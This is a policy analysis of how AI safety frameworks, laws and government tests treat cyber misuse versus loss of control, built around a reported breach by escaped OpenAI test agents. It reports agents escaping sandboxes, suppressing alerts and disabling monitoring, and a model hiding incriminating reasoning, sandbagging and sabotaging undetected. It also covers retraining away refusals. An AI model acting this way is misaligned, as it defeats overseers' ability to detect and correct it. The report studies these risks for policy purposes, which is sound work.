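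Curation means removing harmful material before training, so that the model never learns it. A study by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that filtering in the same line of work used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. They cite another experiment in which filtering failed on gpt-oss. The institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current defences added after training in minutes.

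Filtering training data has succeeded mostly in biology, and that success may not carry over to hacking. A developer can remove much of what a model would need to know about dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. But knowing how software fails helps both programmers who repair it and criminals who exploit it, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. Z.ai took the opposite approach and trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Besides filtering, Amodei sees promise in modular training, which builds a model in separable parts, and cites research on it by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

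Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive enough retraining on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make retraining expensive. But raising the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals from $1,200 to $12,000 would deter amateurs much more than a ransomware gang.

Full-access audits matter more for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because a criminal could retrain the published model. A tester who only sends the model requests learns how the developer's version behaves. Before publication, the developer should also judge what a criminal could make of the model, which a tester can learn by retraining it to be as harmful as possible.

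### Measures that work against both threats

A single pre-release review can cover both misuse and loss of control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, presents the company's evidence on a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It assesses resistance to cyber abuse together with alignment and monitoring. Combining the two assessments makes sense because they need the same specialists and much of the same equipment, and because strong hacking skills make both threats more serious.

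Reviewers still need to assess the two threats separately. Tests with the safeguards off help to estimate the risk of misuse. To estimate the risk of loss of control, testers need to give the model realistic instructions and tempting opportunities to overstep them, within containment that holds if it does. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a closed model that hacks well but obeys instructions may be safe to offer behind filters, yet too dangerous to publish its weights.

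Hardening software reduces the harm from either threat, so defenders can start without knowing which one is coming. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage before offensive abilities become widely available. It wants governments to put advanced AI into defenders' hands and address decades-old problems, including weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells such AI, but security specialists were complaining about neglected maintenance long before OpenAI had any to sell.

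In the invented figures used earlier, loss of control causes $1 million a year in expected harm and misuse causes $10 million. If hardening cut both by a fifth, it would save $2.2 million a year, more than the $1 million a developer could save by preventing every escape. If the two starting figures were swapped, preventing every escape would save $10 million, while hardening would still save $2.2 million. How to divide the money depends on the size of each threat, which nobody has measured.

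Hardening also has limits. The July agents used previously unknown flaws, which patches can't protect against. An old hospital scanner may never receive another update.

### Whether effort on one threat takes from the other

Much of the work on loss of control and misuse draws on different people and budgets. The engineers who isolate OpenAI's test network, for example, do not patch hospital servers. Inside an AI company, however, the two compete for resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which leaves less for other work, including testing what criminals could do with a model. The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the breach.

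Political attention is even scarcer. Legislators who spent the autumn working on a ban on Chinese models in response to the Hugging Face breach would not have changed OpenAI's test network. A government could also make the opposite mistake by regulating tests at a few large companies and assuming that it had dealt with ransomware.

Some measures against one threat make the other harder to manage. Strict filters hinder criminals but have also hindered the victim of a runaway agent. Withholding weights prevents misuse but keeps independent researchers from studying how a model behaves. Casper and colleagues cite the release of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, which let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

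Caution at the leading companies may also give everyone else less warning before open-weight models catch up. In August, Axios reported that some American companies were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese companies pressed on. If open-weight models are about 17 weeks behind and closed developers pause for two weeks to improve containment, the gap shrinks to 15 weeks, assuming open developers keep up their pace. That is a small loss if it prevents a repeat of July's events, but a pause of several months would use up most of the lead.

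The assumption may be too pessimistic. If Chinese developers rely on distillation as heavily as Amodei believes, a delay at the frontier would slow them as well, because they can't learn from an unreleased model. Developers can also use part of a pause to give defenders supervised access to the model, so that the pause helps prevent misuse as well as escapes.

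## How AI companies' safety frameworks separate the two

The largest AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has them. Twelve companies published one after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that these frameworks share, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the company can guard against it. The companies write these commitments themselves, and the wording is often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to establish what each one commits its company to.

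Most frameworks require action when a model reaches a set level of ability. That makes sense for cyber risk, because greater ability worsens the threats from both misuse and loss of control. But once a model reaches that level, the company needs different evidence about each threat, and the frameworks differ in how clearly they require it.

### Two sets of safeguards at OpenAI

OpenAI assessed its 2026 models under the 15 April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published a companion document about its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026) but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

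OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A "High" ability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a "Critical" one opens a new route with no precedent. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

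In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit attackers. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
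- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

The thresholds don't distinguish between misuse and loss of control, but OpenAI lists separate safeguards against a malicious user, who causes harm with the model, and a misaligned model, which causes harm on its own.

OpenAI can address the risk of malicious users by arguing that the model won't help them even if they try to trick it, that monitoring would catch them before the harm grew too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can address the risk of misalignment by arguing that the model can't carry out the harm alone, has good values, reliably follows instructions, or lacks the access it would need, or that overseers would detect and stop it.

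The two sets of safeguards also take effect at different times. A model rated High for cyber ability needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. High ratings for biology or self-improvement don't trigger the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI treats cyber ability differently because a model that can work alone for long periods and get past sandboxes and monitors could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

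OpenAI's staff set out the evidence in two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The weak point of OpenAI's framework is how much evidence it requires. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and lets itself address a given route to harm with just one of the arguments above. It could therefore rely on evidence that a model follows instructions, without showing that anyone could stop the model if it didn't. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but called the framework "totally inadequate,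 especially for misalignment risks". The critique argued that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance.

### What the Critical rating required of Astra

For a Critical cyber model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that the company had yet to work out its response to Critical abilities. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

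On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it promised to extend the framework, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

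OpenAI stopped some of the development work and continued the rest under tighter controls, which isn't a halt in the ordinary sense. It can argue that the framework is meant to ensure adequate safeguards during development, and that it paused whatever lacked them. That reading is reasonable, but it lets OpenAI write the standard and decide when it has met it. In this case, it decided that within three weeks of the first announcement. OpenAI also seems to have released its first Critical model before finishing the update it had expected to make beforehand. In September, it was still applying the April 2025 thresholds.

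The evidence for the rating is strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where OpenAI had reported 76.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also compromised a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

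OpenAI then assessed the two threats separately. On misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping attackers, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past Astra and would almost certainly succeed with Sol. Real attackers also face filters around the model and may lose their accounts. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

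To test for misalignment, OpenAI adapted the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap inspired by the Hugging Face breach. The model could attempt its task or attack the security systems around it. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a second test, an automated reviewer blocked an action the model tried to take, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

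Zero is an impressive result, but how much it proves depends on the number of trials. Zero in 100, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. A broader simulation suggests that some of the problem remains. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol across more than 54,000 tasks modelled on the company's internal coding work.

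Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI found that the model has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed, though OpenAI points out that it had mostly instructed the model to do this. Even so, the monitoring results show that OpenAI might miss Astra's attempts to overstep more easily, although the trap shows that the model makes them less often.

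### One range result, two threats

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity. The paper introduces a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company network whose design went through a security review. Unlike the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route to the goal.

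GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In its own post, the institute gave a median cost of $168 and judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

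Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network, but not necessarily against a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models too much initial access. The difference between Astra and Sol is more informative, since a model released only months earlier could not do the task at all.

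For misuse, the result raises one factor in the chain described earlier, an attacker's success rate with the model. A criminal gang could easily afford $168 per attempt. But the result doesn't show how many criminals can use the model this way. As long as OpenAI keeps the weights private, criminals have to get past its safeguards repeatedly without losing their accounts. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and anybody who downloaded it could remove its safeguards. That estimate may be too early, because Astra's advance over Sol was unusually large.

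For loss of control, the same score helps estimate both the chance that containment fails and the harm an escaped agent could do. It doesn't measure propensity, because the testers told the models to attack. Whether a model scored zero or 12 out of 12, the result doesn't show how often it would try to leave its assigned target.

Zero Energy is nevertheless more worrying for containment than older ranges were, because a sandbox is also a network that specialists have designed to resist intrusion, and nobody deliberately includes a way out. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer can make a sandbox much simpler than a company network and monitor it constantly. But it would be unwise to assume that careful design alone will contain a model with these abilities.

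A Critical cyber rating doesn't show which models are more likely to get out of control. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave the same rating to the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Two models with that rating could still differ greatly in how well they obey. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, not its hacking ability, so a buyer or regulator who saw only the cyber rating would not have known why.

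The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the range results by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That advice is sound whether misuse or loss of control comes first.

### Testing the worst case before publishing weights

OpenAI's framework treats releasing a model's weights as a significant change in how people can use the model, which can make earlier reports on it out of date. Testers are supposed to have the same access that attackers will have. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, testing should therefore include training the model further, as an attacker could.

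*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment OpenAI ran in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it as an agent to solve hacking puzzles.

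OpenAI compared the further-trained versions of gpt-oss with existing open and closed models. They did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

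This is a good way to measure misuse because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals, so it doesn't give the developer credit for safeguards that won't last. The comparison with other open models also estimates marginal risk. The method still doesn't measure the true worst case, because somebody may later find better training methods or tools. OpenAI's own framework treats any single test of ability as a lower bound.

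The experiment provides little evidence about loss of control, because Wallace and colleagues trained the model to do what an attacker wanted rather than testing whether it does things nobody wants. The altered copy could be completely obedient even if the published version kept exceeding its instructions while working for an honest company. To measure that, testers would need to build a trap like the one OpenAI later built for Astra and try it on the published version and on copies that businesses had retrained for harmless purposes.

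Low ability offers some indirect reassurance. If gpt-oss remained mediocre at hacking after training meant to make it good at it, an escaped agent built on it would probably do limited damage. That reasoning fails for a more capable model, and it would fail first for one as capable as Astra.

The framework's safeguards would make it very difficult to publish the weights of a High cyber model, though the framework doesn't prohibit this outright. Its three arguments against malicious users would all be weak once anyone could run and retrain the model.

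OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

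The situation the clause anticipates may already exist. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and the UK institute found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from about that time on narrow hacking tasks. Even so, OpenAI has described stronger safeguards with each release. The clause makes some sense for misuse, because refusing to help a criminal prevents little if he can download an equally capable model. But it also covers safeguards against loss of control, where it makes no sense, because OpenAI's agents don't become safer to run when a Chinese company publishes a model.

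### Danger before release

Critics argue that safety frameworks focused on the decision to release a model and overlooked risks that arise before release. Release is the natural point to act against misuse, but an agent can escape months earlier, as soon as somebody trains or tests it with tools.

OpenAI's framework lists a model's ability to bypass sandboxes and monitors as a risk, requires safeguards before large-scale internal use, and calls for security controls while the company develops High-capability models. But it describes those controls mainly as protection against people who want to steal or misuse a model. It doesn't mention safety tests themselves as a danger, although it requires testers to use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools.

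The July breach happened in that gap because the agents were taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but its framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run with tools. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

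The definition of severe harm also leaves incidents like the July breach outside the framework's main concern. The breach killed nobody and didn't cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so OpenAI could have met its central commitment while its agents spent days in another company's systems. A high threshold keeps attention on catastrophes, but a framework should also require a response to small escapes, because they are the best available evidence about how a large one might begin.

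OpenAI was not the only company to leave some checks until late. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked companies whether outsiders tested a model's safety before or after staff began using it widely. One company said before, another said some tests came before, and a third said after. The survey took place eight months before the breach. Outside tests would also have needed good containment.

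OpenAI has since moved many checks to earlier in development. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before release. Staff can't use a new model until it has passed tests of whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The monitors cover all activity by the company's most capable research models, including during evaluations, and automatically pause the work if a model reaches the internet.

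In September, the new monitoring system detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Containment had failed a second time, after weeks of work to strengthen it. In June, staff had looked at an alarm and let the agents carry on, but this time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

Outsiders can now check some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes a dispute-resolution process and delays before publication. It is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it, but the assessors can examine models long before anyone else can use them. Employees can also propose incidents for public disclosure,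 although the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI's framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates misuse, which includes cyberattacks, from misalignment. The misalignment category covers the risk that a model could reason its way around human control with enough awareness and stealth to succeed. The company described this part as exploratory and suggested automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as a first defence. Astra can keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, an ability that could weaken this defence.

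The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treated the two threats less symmetrically. It had no formal threshold for hacking, but listed it as an ability to investigate and suggested phased access for models that were very good at it, which is roughly what Anthropic later did with Mythos Preview. It covered loss of control under another ability, automated AI research. If a model could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes periodic risk reports.

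Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when its main models were open-weight. Under the framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and assessed how much a model would help somebody cause them. This suited a company deciding whether to publish weights, because if a model would help too much, Meta had to keep it unreleased or stop developing it. The framework had no separate category for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. An escaped agent could cause one of the listed outcomes, but nothing in the framework would have prompted Meta to test whether a model was inclined to do so.

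| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Safeguards against malicious users | A misuse category | An ability to investigate, with no formal threshold | One of two main fields of risk |
| Loss of control | Safeguards against a misaligned model | An exploratory misalignment category | Mainly under automated AI research | No separate category |
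| What triggers action | High or Critical hacking ability | Ability to help attackers, or to undermine human control | Ability to automate AI research; hacking ability prompts investigation | How far a model helps to bring about a catastrophic outcome |
| What the company must then do | Show that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; for Critical, halt until it has set a standard | Review a safety case before release, and for some research abilities before large-scale internal use | Make a case that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals | Add safeguards, withhold the model or stop development, depending on the risk |
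| Publishing weights | Requires tests that include further training | Treated as a way for people to remove safeguards; security measures guard against theft | Security measures guard against theft | Part of the decision to release |

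## How laws and government assessments separate the two

A company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Laws are harder to change, and several laws and bills now cover both cyber misuse and loss of control. The European rules treat the two as separate risks. The American ones describe a runaway agent fairly well, but most of them would barely apply to a criminal who has downloaded a model.

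### Two risks in the European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that choose to sign it can meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter lists cyber offence and loss of control as two of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The others concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and large-scale manipulation of people.

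Cyber offence covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by making such attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out. Loss of control covers cases where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. A criminal who downloads a model can do all three, so an attack they carry out with it belongs under cyber offence. The July breach at Hugging Face belongs under loss of control because OpenAI's agents were not enabling anyone else's attack.

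Signatories follow the same procedure for both risks. They write scenarios of how harm could occur, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it before they continue developing, selling or using the model. But they need to complete the full procedure only before the model goes on the market and after important changes. During development, signatories to the Code run lighter tests at points they choose, so an accident like the one in July could still happen.

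The Code's rules for judging results also emphasise capability. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define levels of danger by what the model can do, and may also include how it tends to behave. This works for cyber offence, but for loss of control, a company could define the levels by capability alone and so give the same rating to a model that follows its instructions and one that repeatedly exceeds them.

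The rules on testing balance the two risks better. Testers must get at least as much out of a model as the relevant criminals could, which suits the assessment of misuse. They must also test it with the tools and software that people are expected to use with it, which matters for loss of control because how often a model oversteps depends heavily on its set-up.

### What a provider can still do after publishing weights

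| Duty in the Code | Provider that keeps the weights | Provider that has published them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model after release | Can examine how customers use its service | Relies on public forums, collections of malware and reports from other people |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model that turns out too dangerous | Can do so at once | Can stop offering the files, but cannot recall copies |
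| Give outside evaluators access | Must arrange it | Has largely done so by publishing |
| Protect the weights from theft | For as long as it holds them | The duty ends |
| Report serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved | The same deadlines, but it may never learn |

The Code doesn't forbid publishing a model that is good at hacking, but it requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by further training. It also tells companies to take their release plans into account, and requires a safety margin in case safeguards fail or the model becomes more capable later. Nobody has yet built safeguards that survive determined retraining, so a strict regulator could conclude that a company may not publish a model whose hacking ability would be unacceptable without safeguards. A more lenient regulator could accept the company's argument that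 the benefits of openness make up for the risk.

A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, nine days after they gained access. A signatory in the same position would have had until 25 July to report. A company that monitors its agents badly gets a later deadline, and if nobody traces an attack to a published model, the five-day period never starts.

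The Code also leaves a gap in containment. It counts AI models among the possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, and calls for sandboxes to stop a model from copying its own weights. This duty is part of the security rules, which stop applying once the weights are public and exempt any model less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since thieves could download something better, but an agent running on the weaker model can still break into a company. A signatory's general duty to keep risks acceptable could fill the gap, although none of the eight safeguards that Samwald and colleagues give as examples is an isolated test environment.

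### California's definition of catastrophic risk

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the legislature was concerned about "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and its examples included AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

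The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
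- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

An attack by a criminal using a downloaded model doesn't clearly fit any of these. The clause on weapons doesn't mention cyberattacks. The clause on cyberattacks applies only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model, so it excludes a gang that chooses its targets and checks on its agents, however much damage the gang does. If the gang launched the same agents and stopped watching, the attack might count. It would be hard to decide what "meaningful" supervision is. For example, the Russian-speaking spy whom Anthropic caught mostly adjusted the agents' instructions while they did the work.

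The clause on evasion doesn't cover criminal use of an open-weight model either. A model that does what a criminal wants isn't evading its user, and it can't evade its developer's control because the developer has no control over copies of published weights. If somebody strips out the model's refusals, the person has done that, even if one could argue that the model has escaped its developer's control.

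Even a completely unsupervised attack would have to do enormous damage to reach the law's threshold. If criminals used a model for 1,000 ransomware attacks that each did $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Harm from misuse is often spread out like this. The law therefore covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon but, in most cases, not one that helps someone hack.

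### The suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach closely matches the conduct in SB 53. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But they killed nobody, and no one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names two legal grounds for the suit, both more general than SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

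Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, of which it had disclosed only 27. Some of these incidents may have been trivial.

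*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a further allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the breach. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

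The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian OpenAI had misled, they could reach billions of dollars. In either case, the order to change practices probably matters more than the money.

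The same approach would be much less effective against the publisher of an open-weight model. A deception claim depends on what a company told the public, and Z.ai said openly that it would be unable to control how people used GLM-5.3. A public nuisance claim might still be possible, but a judge couldn't order anyone to retrieve 410,000 downloads the way they can order OpenAI to repair its test network. Z.ai is also in China, where an order from San Francisco would have little effect.

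### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted to the breach. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down altogether. The companies would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

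The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that an identical breach would not appear to trigger the emergency power. This may be because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI itself traced the breach to its agents.

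The government could argue that the exemption no longer applied once the agents had left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could rely on that phrase. Some exemption is sensible, because good testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and shouldn't have to report every time they succeed. Congress could keep this benefit but end the exemption as soon as a model accesses a system outside the test.

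The bill would also not cover most unreleased models. It applies to a company that offers the technology to others through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. About 95 per cent of the agents in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold. If "technology" means a single model rather than a family of models, the bill might not cover a popular new model at first either, since a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025.

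The bill does more about misuse than its name suggests, but only for closed models. Companies would need to be able to suspend any account that risked breaking the law. An attack could also count as an incident if it did at least $100 million of damage and the model's conduct was "unintended by a developer or operator". A criminal's use of a closed service to attack a hospital chain could meet the second condition, since the developer would not have intended it. The same words arguably fit an attack with a downloaded copy, but the Secretary would have no company to send the order to. A developer that only publishes weights runs no hosted service, and a criminal gang is unlikely to meet the $500 million revenue threshold. Homeland Security could widen the definitions by rule, and the bill requires it to consider how companies make weights available, but a new rule still couldn't enable anyone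 to shut down copies on other people's machines.

### Later federal bills

The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* borrows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the clause on weapons, so an attack can count even if a person supervises the model. The help must be "assistance that is not publicly available". This requirement resembles marginal risk and has the same weakness. The first company to publish a model with a new hacking ability would be covered, but the next could argue that the help was already publicly available.

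The July text also treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would have to publish the results before or when they release such a model, which is the right timing for assessing misuse risk.

The bill sets very different reporting rules for the two threats. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it harmed nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer's commentary on the bill, takes this to include any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' first escapes, though the bill doesn't define loss of control and a company might dispute whether a brief escape counts. A developer would have to report misuse only if a catastrophic risk had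 caused harm, so it could learn that criminals had used its model against 20 hospitals and have no incident to report.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this power would cover a model that a company had not released. It could stop a planned release of weights, but it would have little effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

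In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy took a different approach, proposing a bill on liability. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. This would partly address Schneier's question about why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. Criminals who hack with AI are already breaking the law, so the bill would change most for companies whose agents hack by accident. For open-weight models, the difficult question is whether a publisher should be liable for what a stranger does with a copy. If courts always held the publisher liable, American companies would in effect have to stop publishing capable models.

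By December, Congress had three broader proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced much of SB 53.

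The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing suits the problem of open weights well, since nobody can reverse the decision after release. It suits loss of control less well, because that can happen before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the company was never going to apply for a licence to release the main model involved. An American licence also couldn't stop a Chinese company from posting its weights on a server outside the United States.

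### What government evaluators measure

Government institutes make a similar division in their assessments. For open-weight models, they mostly publish results that bear on misuse. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports how capable the model is and how well its safeguards hold up. It found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in something an agent reads. None of these tests was designed to check whether GLM-5.2 would attack somebody unprompted.

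Britain's AISI also focuses on misuse in its comparison of open and closed models. It describes the danger of publishing highly cyber-capable models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and warns readers not to use its results to draw conclusions about anything other than hacking ability.

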